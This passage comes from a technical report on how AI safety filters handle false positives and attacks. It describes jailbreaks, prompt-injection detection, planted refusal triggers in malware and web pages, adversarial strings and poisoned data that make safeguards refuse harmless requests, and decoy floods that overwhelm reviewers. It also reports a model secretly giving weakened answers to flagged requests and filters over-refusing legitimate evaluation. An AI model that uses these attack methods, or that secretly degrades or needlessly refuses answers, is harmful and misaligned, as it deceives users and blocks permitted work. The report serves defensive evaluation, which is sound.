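| First cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production cascade | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is in cost. The 2025 system had a refusal rate of 0.38%, but the researchers' new version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, so comparison with the 2025 figure overstates the fall in refusals. The production cascade refuses slightly more than the two systems before it.

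The evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts of vulnerabilities are small. If the production cascade were as easy to break as the earlier design, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. The researchers also changed the questions and the payment scheme between tests.

An attack can still be within reach when the discovery rate is low. No participant in the paid program found a single method that got answers to all eight questions past the first cascade, but experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The rate also depends on how attackers use their queries, since sending thousands of near-identical prompts lowers it without making the system any safer.

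### Weighting false positives more heavily

Google DeepMind's probes for its Gemini models look for requests for help with cyberattacks. False positives are hard to avoid in this area, because people who defend computer systems ask about the same weaknesses as people who attack them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates on several datasets:

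> loss = (w₁ · error₁ + w₂ · error₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

False positives on ordinary requests have a weight of 50, and false negatives have a weight of 5. Flagging one more ordinary request in a hundred therefore counts as much as missing ten more attacks in a hundred. False positives on "hard negatives", which are harmless cybersecurity requests that resemble attacks, have a weight of only 2.

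This may look like a strange choice for a team that expects attackers to disguise their requests. But the weights apply to error rates, and attacks make up a tiny share of traffic. If that share is π, weighting the rates 50 to 5 is the same as treating one missed attack as

> (5/50) · (1 − π)/π

times as bad as one false positive. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a miss counts as about 1,000 false positives.

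Another reason to be careful about accepting more false positives is that attackers can adapt. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. A lower threshold for flagging would continue to inconvenience ordinary users even after attackers found a way around it, which might happen soon.

Putting too much weight on false positives makes a filter miss more attacks. Kramár and colleagues first gave false negatives a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because their probes were missing so many attacks. The table shows the effect on the probe they selected for further tests. The last column shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job.

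| Test data | Probe, false negatives weighted 1 | Probe, false negatives weighted 5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Hard negatives flagged | 2% | 7% | 14% |
| Plain attack requests missed | 17% | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns missed | 39% | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8% | 2% | 9% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 70% | 42% | 21% |

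The change in weight lowers the probe's threshold, which helps more against disguised attacks than against plain ones. It adds about 4,900 false positives per million ordinary requests. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, about 100 attacks arrive alongside that million. The probe catches 8 more of them if attackers send plain requests, which is about 600 added false positives per extra attack caught. If attackers disguise their requests as stories, it catches 27 more, or about 180 false positives for each.

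The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than plain requests, perhaps because the wording of a jailbreak is itself a warning sign. Stories, which another model wrote in a single attempt each, were much harder to catch. Kramár and colleagues found that showing the model the results of its earlier attempts worked no better than having it start afresh each time.

Very long inputs pose the same trade-off as erase-and-check, where each additional check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. Some of the test inputs had hundreds of thousands of tokens, with a harmful request buried in code. A probe that took a weighted average over the whole input missed 88% of these attacks, because the surrounding code outweighed the request in the average. Probes that used the highest-scoring tokens instead could catch every attack, but one of them also flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. The selected probe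 averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless inputs.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Kramár and colleagues also combined the two. Unlike Anthropic's cascade, theirs lets the probe flag a request by itself. The probe passes requests with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the roughly 8% in between to Flash. The cascade had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the error bars overlap. Google has since deployed probes based on this research.

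### When a weaker model answers instead

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's support page, classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. If they flag a request, the company's next-most-capable model can usually answer it instead. In those cases, a false positive gives the user a somewhat worse answer rather than a refusal.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. The company expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The broad filter also let it release the model to users outside biology without first working out exactly which biology questions were dangerous.

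Users still complained about these interventions. The founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models told Axios that they were part of the reason customers wanted to rely less on Claude (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The filters also made the model hard to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (June 2026) reports that several independent organisations could not test Fable 5 fully because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, Opus 4.8 answered every time.

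In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the filter still covers virology and toxicology. If nearly every biology query triggered the filter before, roughly one in seven may still do so. Axios reports that some users could also expect about 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity by September. Interventions can drop because the classifier is more accurate or because its threshold is higher, and only a test under attack can show which.

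Anthropic also tried having Fable 5 give weaker answers, without telling users, when a classifier flagged certain requests about developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or openly refuse.

Anthropic gave its reason for hiding the response in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause very few false positives. An attacker who sees every flag can keep changing a request until the flag disappears, much as a spammer can send test messages to learn which words help a message get past a filter.

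However, a hidden false positive does more damage than a visible one. A researcher who sees a refusal can rephrase the question or use another model, but one who receives a weakened answer may trust it. Anthropic soon called the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did.

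## Which numbers should a robustness report contain?

The most useful number is the share of harmful inputs that a filter still catches under attack, at a threshold that keeps false positives on ordinary traffic within a limit chosen in advance. Many published evaluations instead report accuracy or the area under the ROC curve, which can favour the weaker filter. The share caught can also mislead if the benign test data don't resemble real traffic, the attacks are old, or the judge who scores the attacks makes mistakes.

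### How common metrics can favour the wrong filter

Suppose two spam filters have thresholds that make each flag 1% of legitimate mail, and attackers can add up to 20 words to a message. Filter A weighs innocent words against suspicious ones. It catches 95% of unaltered spam, but only 40% once spammers add innocent words. Filter B is monotone, so it ignores innocent words. It catches 80% of spam with or without the additions. However, someone who added suspicious words to legitimate mail could make filter B flag 90% of it, while filter A would flag only 20%.

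The table compares the filters on a test set that is half spam. The areas under the ROC curve (AUROC) are assumed, and the other figures follow from the rates above. F1 combines the share of spam caught with the share of flags that are correct (precision). Two-sided robust accuracy is the share of all messages that a filter classifies correctly when attackers may alter both spam and legitimate mail.

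| Measure | Filter A | Filter B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 97% | 89.5% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Two-sided robust accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| Spam caught under attack | 40% | 80% |

If spammers are the only attackers, B is clearly better. It misses a third as much disguised spam as A and blocks no more legitimate mail. But the first four measures all favour A. Accuracy, F1 and AUROC come from unaltered messages, so they don't reflect A's fall from 95% to 40%. Two-sided robust accuracy includes the attack, but it also lowers B's score for false positives that nobody is trying to cause.

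Accuracy on disguised spam would give the right order here. But when harm is rare, accuracy, like total error, barely reflects missed attacks.

### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

A better method starts from the false positive rate α that the operator can accept. The evaluator sets the threshold t_α so that the filter flags a share α of a sample of benign traffic, then leaves it alone while attackers do their worst. The result is

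> D(α) = Pr( the lowest score in A(x) is above t_α | x is harmful ),

where A(x) is again the set of everything an attacker could turn x into. This is one minus the attacked false negative rate.

Biggio and colleagues did something similar when they held false positives at 0.5% in their tests on malicious PDF files. Recent work on language models more often cites research on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Rezaei and Liu (2020) complained in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* that studies of these attacks left out their false positive rates, which were often high. Most examples are not in any given training set, so an attack with many false positives has little practical use.

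Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, proposed measuring how many training-set members an attack identifies at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower. Most earlier attacks did badly on this measure. The paper's own attack was ten times as powerful at low false positive rates. In membership inference the classifier belongs to the attacker, but the same reasoning applies to a filter whose inputs are mostly benign.

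### Adding the size of the attack

A filter with certificates allows a fuller report, because the evaluator can also vary the size of the attack. Pfrommer and colleagues define a certified-accuracy surface for this purpose. For their feature-convex networks, with S, K and G as in the earlier formula for the certified radius, its height at attack size r and threshold t is

> Γ(r, t) = the share of harmful inputs with S > t and (S − t) / (K · G) ≥ r.

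The image in the earlier example had a score of 3 and a certified radius of 1.41 at a threshold of 0. Raising the threshold to 1 shrinks the radius to 0.94, so the image no longer counts towards certified detection at r = 1.

When r is zero, the surface gives the ordinary detection rate at each threshold, which is the information in an ROC curve. At a fixed threshold, it shows how certified detection falls as the attack grows. Pfrommer and colleagues plot the surface with the difference in accuracy between the two classes on one axis, instead of the threshold. An operator with a cap on false positives would find the false positive rate more useful on that axis.

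S and G don't depend on the threshold, so computing them once for each input gives the whole surface. For most other certification methods, the whole surface would take too much computation, so Pfrommer and colleagues compared methods only at the threshold where accuracy is the same on both classes. The ranking could be different at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so we can't tell from their comparison which method would certify the largest number of harmful inputs at that rate.

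Certified detection is a lower bound on the detection rate under any attack of size r or less. Testing with real attacks of that size gives an upper bound on the worst-case rate, since a stronger attack may exist. Reporting both shows how much uncertainty remains about the worst case.

### Detectors at low false positive rates

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) measured prompt injection detectors this way. Their test had about 24,000 inputs, including chatbot messages, harmless tasks from applications built on language models, and similar tasks with injected instructions. They adjusted each detector's threshold to reach several target false positive rates. The last three rows of the table show versions of their own detector built on different base models.

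| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | Attacks caught at 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| PIGuard, under its old name InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

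PromptGuard has a much higher AUROC than PIGuard, but PIGuard catches more attacks when false positives are limited to 1%. At a 0.1% limit, PromptGuard catches more. Because the ranking can depend on the false positive limit, an evaluator has to choose that limit before comparing detectors.

PromptShield's lead is partly due to its training. Jacob and colleagues generated many of the training and test attacks with the same four techniques, though they used different phrases and source tasks. They also set the thresholds on the test data and write that they should have used separate data.

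*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found even larger gaps between AUROC and detection. It tested four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's activations or gradients, using four chat models and 12 families of jailbreak. On Llama 2, the MTK detector had an AUROC of 0.942 against SAA, a family of attacks that add a suffix to a request, but it caught only 11% of these attacks at a 5% false positive rate. If the scores of both classes followed bell curves with equal spread, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 72% at the same false positive rate.

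The SAA prompts follow one template, and most of their scores seem to lie in a narrow band just below the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues let the false positive rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection rose to 100%. When the false positive rate was limited to 1%, no detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average across the 12 families, although average AUROCs were as high as 0.96.

### Which benign traffic sets the threshold?

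A false positive rate measured on one kind of benign traffic may not hold for another. Tehabsim and colleagues set detectors' thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to benign prompts from real chatbot users in the ToxicChat dataset. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these prompts, depending on the chat model. Because the thresholds came from only 200 prompts, chance could explain rates of up to about 9%, but most of the detectors' rates were higher.

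Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts lowered MTK's false positive rate on Llama 2 from 23.6% to 5.4%, but it also lowered average detection from 96.5% to 57%. An evaluation that used only curated prompts would have reported 96.5% detection with a false positive rate of about 5%, and neither threshold achieved both on real users' prompts. The false positive rate differed between the two kinds of prompts because real users write differently from the people who wrote the curated prompts, not because anyone had attacked the benign traffic. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts carried over better to another, though not exactly.

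Benign prompts about security are especially likely to cause false positives. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts. But it flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts selected from public collections for topics such as security and system prompts. No threshold in any of five training runs brought this rate down to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or higher.

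They also tried adding 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data. On 600 test prompts written for the benchmark, the false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1%. On the prompts from public collections, the rate fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. A developer who tested only on prompts written in the same style as the new training data would have thought the problem was solved.

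The threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 across the five runs, which differed only in their random seeds and performed about equally well. A raw threshold reported without the error rates it produces is therefore of little use to anyone who retrains the detector.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested detectors on the text that AI agents receive from tools such as calendars and banking systems. To get benign examples, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacks present. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30% of the tool outputs in AgentDojo and 67% of those in τ-bench.

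An agent often needs several tool outputs to finish a task, and one false positive can stop the task. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo outputs, including a message that only confirmed a password change. It flagged at least one output in 59.8% of tasks. For an agent's users, the share of tasks stopped is a more informative false positive rate than the share of outputs flagged.

### How many flags are correct

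Even a very low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 0.1% of benign ones, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. A million requests then include 100 harmful ones, of which the filter catches 90. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign requests. Only 90 of the 1,090 flags, or about 8%, are correct. In general,

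> precision = π · D / (π · D + (1 − π) · F),

where π is the prevalence of harm, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate. For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the filter could flag only about one benign request in 11,000. Attacks lower precision too. If attackers reduced detection to 30%, fewer than 3% of flags would be correct, though the number of false positives would be the same.

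Shire and Kim calculated how the precision of their detector would change with the mix of traffic, keeping its threshold fixed.

| Benign inputs for each injection | Precision |
| --- | --- |
| 9 (90:10) | 0.893 |
| 99 (99:1) | 0.431 |
| 999 (999:1) | 0.070 |

F1 also falls because it includes precision. The filter in the worked example would have an F1 of 0.95 on a test set that was half harmful, and 0.15 on its real traffic. F1 scores therefore can't be meaningfully compared between test sets with different proportions of harmful content. If a report gives the detection rate and the false positive rate separately, each operator can calculate precision for their own traffic.

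### Why fixed attack sets overstate robustness

Many evaluations test a filter on a fixed set of known attacks. For each harmful request x, this covers only one or a few members of A(x), but D(α) depends on the member with the lowest score. The measured detection rate is therefore an upper bound on D(α), apart from sampling error.

An average over a fixed set of attacks can be misleading because attackers don't choose their methods at random. On Llama 3, MTK caught 74% of attacks on average across the 12 families at a 5% false positive rate, but only 0.2% of SAA attacks. An attacker who discovered this would use only SAA. The lowest detection rate for any family is a better estimate of what a determined attacker would face, though it doesn't account for families nobody has invented yet.

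Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter has a 95% chance of catching each new disguise and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one through.

Another problem is that a detector may have been trained on inputs much like those in the test. Liu compared 15 detectors on three benchmarks. The table shows the share of injected inputs that each of five of these detectors caught at a 1% false positive rate.

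| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

The best detector on BIPIA was almost useless on AgentDojo. Across all 15 detectors, the rank correlation between those two benchmarks was 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. False positive rates were more consistent across the agent benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.67. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, also found that the best detector changed with the test data.

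PIGuard's training data explains its result on BIPIA. The data included 1,116 inputs from that benchmark, but none contained the attack strings Liu used for testing. PIGuard had also seen 53 of the 62 attack instructions in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts, never inside tool outputs. It caught 52% of the outputs containing instructions it had seen and 56% of the outputs containing instructions it hadn't. Training on inputs with the same form as the test inputs helped more than having seen the attack instructions. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, had trained on agent-style inputs, and Liu found no overlap between its data and the benchmarks.

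The exact percentages are less certain than they look. The AgentDojo test had 585 benign outputs, so a 1% limit on false positives allows only five. Liu also set the thresholds on the same benign outputs used for the test, which favours every detector. Neither problem could explain a fall from 95% to 2%.

The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence or feedback from it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero.

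Even an adaptive test gives only an upper bound on the detection rate, and that bound is more informative if the report states how hard the attackers tried. The vulnerability discovery rate used for Anthropic's filters is one way to report this. A fresh sample of ordinary traffic is enough to measure the false positive rate, since one-sided attackers don't alter benign inputs.

### When the judge is wrong

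Measuring whether an attack on a language model succeeded requires a judge, usually another model, to classify the response as harmful or harmless. The defence looks weaker than it is if the judge labels harmless responses as harmful, and stronger than it is if the judge misses harmful ones.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier found 97% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. The other three judges, general-purpose models prompted for the task, found between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses.

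These errors can make the same defence look strong or weak. Gao's figures imply that the classifier labelled about 16% of harmless responses harmful. One of the general-purpose judges mislabelled only about 1% of harmless responses but detected just 17% of harmful ones. If attacks on a defence actually succeeded 10% of the time, the measured success rate would be about 24% with the classifier and about 3% with that judge.

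Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. In this example, that lowers the classifier's 24% only to 20%, because precision falls when harmful responses are rarer than in the sample used to measure it. A better correction uses the judge's two error rates:

> true success rate = (reported rate − F) / (R − F),

where R is the share of harmful responses that the judge finds and F is the share of harmless ones that it calls harmful. For the classifier, this gives (24 − 16) / (97 − 16), or about 10%.

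The formula works only if R and F are the same for the attacks under test, and they often aren't. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports on 6,642 hand-labelled responses from four models under several kinds of attack. An automated judge had already called all of them harmful, but the human labellers agreed with it on only 1,437. Four other judges, tested on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Their accuracy varied with the attack, the model under attack and the type of request.

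Attacks that make many attempts are especially likely to benefit from a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless responses as harmful, and its errors are independent, an attacker who collects 100 harmless responses has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, gained disproportionately from such errors.

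The definition of harm also matters. The human labellers in that study counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. Tehabsim and colleagues applied a stricter standard to 40 responses that an automated judge had labelled harmful, and found that only three gave help someone could act on. They therefore reported how many attack prompts each detector caught, not how much harm it prevented.

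### What to report

A report on a safety filter should include:

- the limit on false positives, the benign traffic used to set the threshold, and the false positive rate on fresh traffic from real users, with confidence bounds;
- the false positive rate on harmless inputs that resemble attacks;
- the detection rate under adaptive attack at that threshold, both overall and for the worst family of attacks;
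- what the attackers could change, what they knew about the filter, and how much time and how many queries they used;
- certified detection at several attack sizes, if the filter has certificates;
- the share of flags that would be correct at a stated prevalence of harm;
- any overlap between the filter's training data and the test data;
- the definition of a successful attack, and the judge's error rates on a hand-labelled sample of responses from the same test.

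## When do attackers also want false positives?

Attackers want false positives when somebody else bears the consequences of the flag. A chatbot user gains nothing from a refusal, but a malware author may gain if an AI scanner refuses to read a file, and a merchant may gain if a filter blocks a competitor. In such cases, a low false positive rate on unaltered traffic is not enough. The operator also has to make it hard for attackers to alter benign inputs so that they get flagged, or change what happens after a flag.

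### The argument for a one-sided attacker

Kumar and colleagues prove guarantees only for harmful prompts, because a user has little reason to make a safe prompt look harmful and get it refused.

The assumption that attackers seek only false negatives depends on the person who writes the prompt also getting the refusal. That is true when someone types into a chatbot, but it is often false for an AI agent, whose prompt may include web pages, emails and files written by strangers who will never see the refusal.

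To cover such cases, let B(x) be the set of all the things that someone who wants a flag can turn a benign input x into, including x itself. The attacked false positive rate is

> FPR_B(t) = Pr( the highest score in B(x) is > t | x is benign ).

Two-sided robustness at levels α and β requires a single threshold t with FPR_B(t) ≤ α and FNR_A(t) ≤ β. The sets A(x) and B(x) can be very different because different people may carry out the two attacks. A spammer can rewrite a whole message, while someone who wants a rival's post removed may only be able to add a comment below it.

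Some defences against one-sided attackers make this second attack trivial. Suppose a filter is monotone, so that adding content never lowers the score, and some text z scores above the threshold by itself. Any benign input with z added then scores at least as high as z, so the filter flags it. If an attacker can add z to every benign input, FPR_B is 100%. An ordinary filter might still pass some of these inputs, because innocent content can offset suspicious content, which is the same property that good-word attacks exploit.

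### Blocking someone else's requests

*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) studies an attacker who wants a language model to refuse a victim's harmless requests. Many applications add a fixed template to whatever the user types. The attacker inserts a short string into the victim's template, either by exploiting a software vulnerability or by tricking the victim into installing an altered template, so the string is included in every request.

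The tests covered three versions of Llama Guard (Meta's stand-alone filter) and three chat models that refuse requests themselves. The requests were ordinary questions, programming tasks, and problems in maths, logic and reading. The table shows the share of requests each safeguard blocked when the attacker knew its parameters and when the attacker could only send it queries.

| Safeguard | Parameters known, string at the end | Parameters known, random position | Queries only, string at the end | Queries only, random position |
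| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | 53.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | 79.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 83.5% | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| Vicuna | 99.9% | 94.3% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | not tested | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 15.5% | 12.0% |

Each new version of Llama Guard was easier to attack than the last. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers had paid too little attention to attacks that cause false positives.

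GPT-4o was much more resistant. Strings made for Llama Guard 3 blocked 66% of requests to Llama Guard 2 but only 0.7% of requests to GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that stronger reasoning protects a model from meaningless strings, but they didn't test this. Even a 12% refusal rate would be a serious fault in a product.

The attacker needs a lot of access, and someone who can rewrite a victim's configuration files could simply break the application. Zhang and colleagues argue that unexplained refusals are stealthier than a shutdown, but a victim who inspects the template can still find the string and delete it.

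In another scenario, the attacker supplies training data to a company that is adapting a model. After training on ten examples of harmless requests met with refusals, GPT-3.5 refused 57% of harmless requests, but GPT-4o refused only 2%. With 20 examples that taught the model to refuse when a chosen phrase was present, the rates rose to 78% for GPT-3.5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o on requests containing the phrase.

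Zhang and colleagues tried two existing jailbreak defences, and neither solved the problem. One randomly alters the prompt, and the other adds protective text to it. Both reduced the number of harmless requests blocked under attack. But with these defences in place and no attack, the safeguards caught fewer than 30% of harmful prompts and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones.

These models are old, and no published study appears to have repeated the measurements on current safeguards. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the attack without testing it. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) proposes a version that needs less access, because the attacker only has to add a document to the collection that a system searches before answering questions. The system retrieves this document when anyone asks one of several chosen questions, and the text in it makes the model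 refuse. The system still answers all other questions, so an operator who watches only the overall refusal rate might not notice.

### Text that makes an AI stop reading

Anthropic's developer documentation included a test string that made Claude refuse, so that developers could check how their applications handled refusals. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains how outsiders could misuse it by planting it in documents, tool outputs or shared chats. Anthropic had patched this by May 2026. The string was a deliberate feature, so its effect isn't evidence of how accurate Claude's classifiers are, but the case does show what people do when they can easily force a flag.

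The blogger Aphyr, annoyed by spam from language models, added the string to every page of a personal website to trigger the flag. When a stranger asked Claude about one of those pages, Claude stopped the conversation.

In a shared chat, one participant could stop the model for everyone by posting the string. Applications often resend the whole conversation with each new message, so the model would keep refusing until somebody removed the string. Anthropic's sample code therefore resets the conversation after a refusal. Frichette advises operators to watch for sudden rises in refusals and to have a fallback, such as a fixed rule or a human.

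Attackers can also force a refusal to escape inspection. Olejnik gives the example of an automated assessment that asks a model to examine a submitted document. If the document contains a refusal trigger, the run can end before the checks take place.

Malware authors have tried to cause a false negative in a scanner by triggering a false positive in its guardrail. The security company ESET found a malicious script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a comment with a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. The comment had no effect when the script ran, but a language model scanning the file might refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* points out that the underlying model may be able to identify the malware, but a guardrail that triggers first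 cuts off its answer.

ESET does not report whether the trick worked. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, studied 84 malware samples containing text aimed at AI analysts. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That figure isn't a refusal rate, because the techniques included other kinds of planted text. For example, a comment in one script claimed that the script only generated prime numbers.

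Scanners that don't rely on a language model are unaffected. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis of similar malware which found that conventional methods, such as matching known patterns and watching a program's behaviour, still worked. ESET recommends that no single language model have sole authority to declare code safe, and that a missing answer trigger further checks. An operator could also quarantine any file that makes the scanner refuse, so that the planted request would help to catch the malware.

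Defenders can use forced refusals too. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for detecting intruders, hid short strings in fake credentials to trip the safety filters of any AI agent that read them. *Tracebit says context bombs can derail AI cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on 152 simulated attacks by agents running on five leading models. One such string cut the share of attacks that gained administrator privileges from 57% to 5%. According to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks* (2026), references to dangerous biology reliably stopped Western models, and references to politically sensitive topics stopped Chinese ones. If developers made their filters robust to planted triggers, both legitimate agents and hackers' agents would be harder to disrupt.

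### Flooding the reviewers

An attacker can also produce false alarms to hide a real attack among them. Suppose a detector catches 90% of intrusions, and its operators can investigate 100 alerts a day. On a normal day there are 90 alerts, 10 of them real, so the operators investigate them all. An intruder then sends 9,910 harmless inputs that set off the detector. If the operators pick alerts at random, each real one now has a 1% chance of an investigation. The detector still catches 90% of intrusions, but the operators investigate only 0.9% of them. In general,

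> share of attacks investigated = D · c / N, when N > c,

where D is the detection rate, c is the number of alerts the operators can investigate and N is the total number of alerts.

The intruder can take up the review team's time by submitting decoys that get flagged, without altering anyone else's inputs. Investigating the highest scores first may not help, because the decoys don't have to do anything harmful, so the intruder can make them look as suspicious as they like. Grouping similar alerts and limiting how many from one source can enter the queue may help more, although an intruder with many accounts can partly get around both.

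Raising the threshold to reduce alerts would let more attacks through. An operator might do this unintentionally by resetting the threshold each week using recent traffic that includes the decoys.

Attackers can also slow down language models that check an agent's actions. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes planted text that makes such a guardrail reason at length, using 13 to 63 times as many tokens and taking up to 148 times as long. One poisoned document can also delay other agents that share the guardrail. If the system allows actions when the guardrail runs out of time, harmful ones can get through. If it blocks them, the attacker can stop everyone's work without causing any misclassification. ESET suggests that attackers could similarly gain time by steering agents towards actions that require human review.

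### False positives without an attacker

Most false positives occur without an attacker. A user may ask a harmless question that resembles a harmful one, and filters often learn in training to wrongly flag such questions. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired 417 harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topics, such as a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved. Llama Guard flagged 6% of the harmless prompts, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 flagged 14%, and PromptGuard flagged all of them. The test included no harmless prompts on other topics, so it doesn't show how much the topics raised these rates.

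Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary benign prompts, then tested it on benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. They also retrained each detector with such prompts labelled as benign. In the last two columns, the first figure is from before this retraining and the second is from after it.

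| Detector | Ordinary benign prompts flagged | Lookalikes flagged | Jailbreaks caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SelfDefend | 4% | 55% / 26% | 99% / 99% |
| HSF | 5% | 32% / 27% | 38% / 23% |
| GradCuff | 5% | 12% / 8% | 90% / 85% |
| GradSafe | 4% | 9% / 8% | 71% / 67% |
| HiddenDetect | 5% | 6% / 4% | 83% / 80% |
| SmoothLLM | 6% | 4% / 2% | 95% / 81% |
| SaP | 4% | 3% / 1% | 73% / 41% |

Lookalikes greatly increased false positives for SelfDefend and HSF, but not for SmoothLLM or SaP. Retraining helped SelfDefend most, without reducing the share of jailbreaks it caught. The other detectors produced fewer false positives after retraining but also caught fewer jailbreaks. The researchers' own detector, MTK, flagged only 2% of lookalikes, but its reference examples already included some lookalikes. As described earlier, it did much worse on benign prompts from real chatbot users.

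An operator can estimate the harm from lookalikes, benign requests that resemble harmful ones, from how common they are. If they make up 1% of benign requests, SelfDefend's overall false positive rate rises only from 4% to about 4.5%. But an attacker who wants false positives can concentrate them on one victim, as Zhang, Xiong and Mao did when they got nearly all of a user's requests blocked. A test on lookalikes therefore cannot replace a test in which people try to get benign inputs flagged.

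### Choosing the requirement

An operator can decide which kind of robustness to ask for as follows:

1. List every part of the input and everyone who can alter it.
2. For each of these people, ask what they would gain if the classifier missed something harmful, and what they would gain if it flagged something benign.
3. Write down what a flag triggers and who bears the cost.
4. If nobody who can alter or submit a benign input gains from a flag, ask for one-sided robustness, with a cap on false positives for unaltered inputs.
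5. If somebody does gain, try to remove the gain by changing what a flag triggers. If that isn't possible, ask for two-sided robustness.

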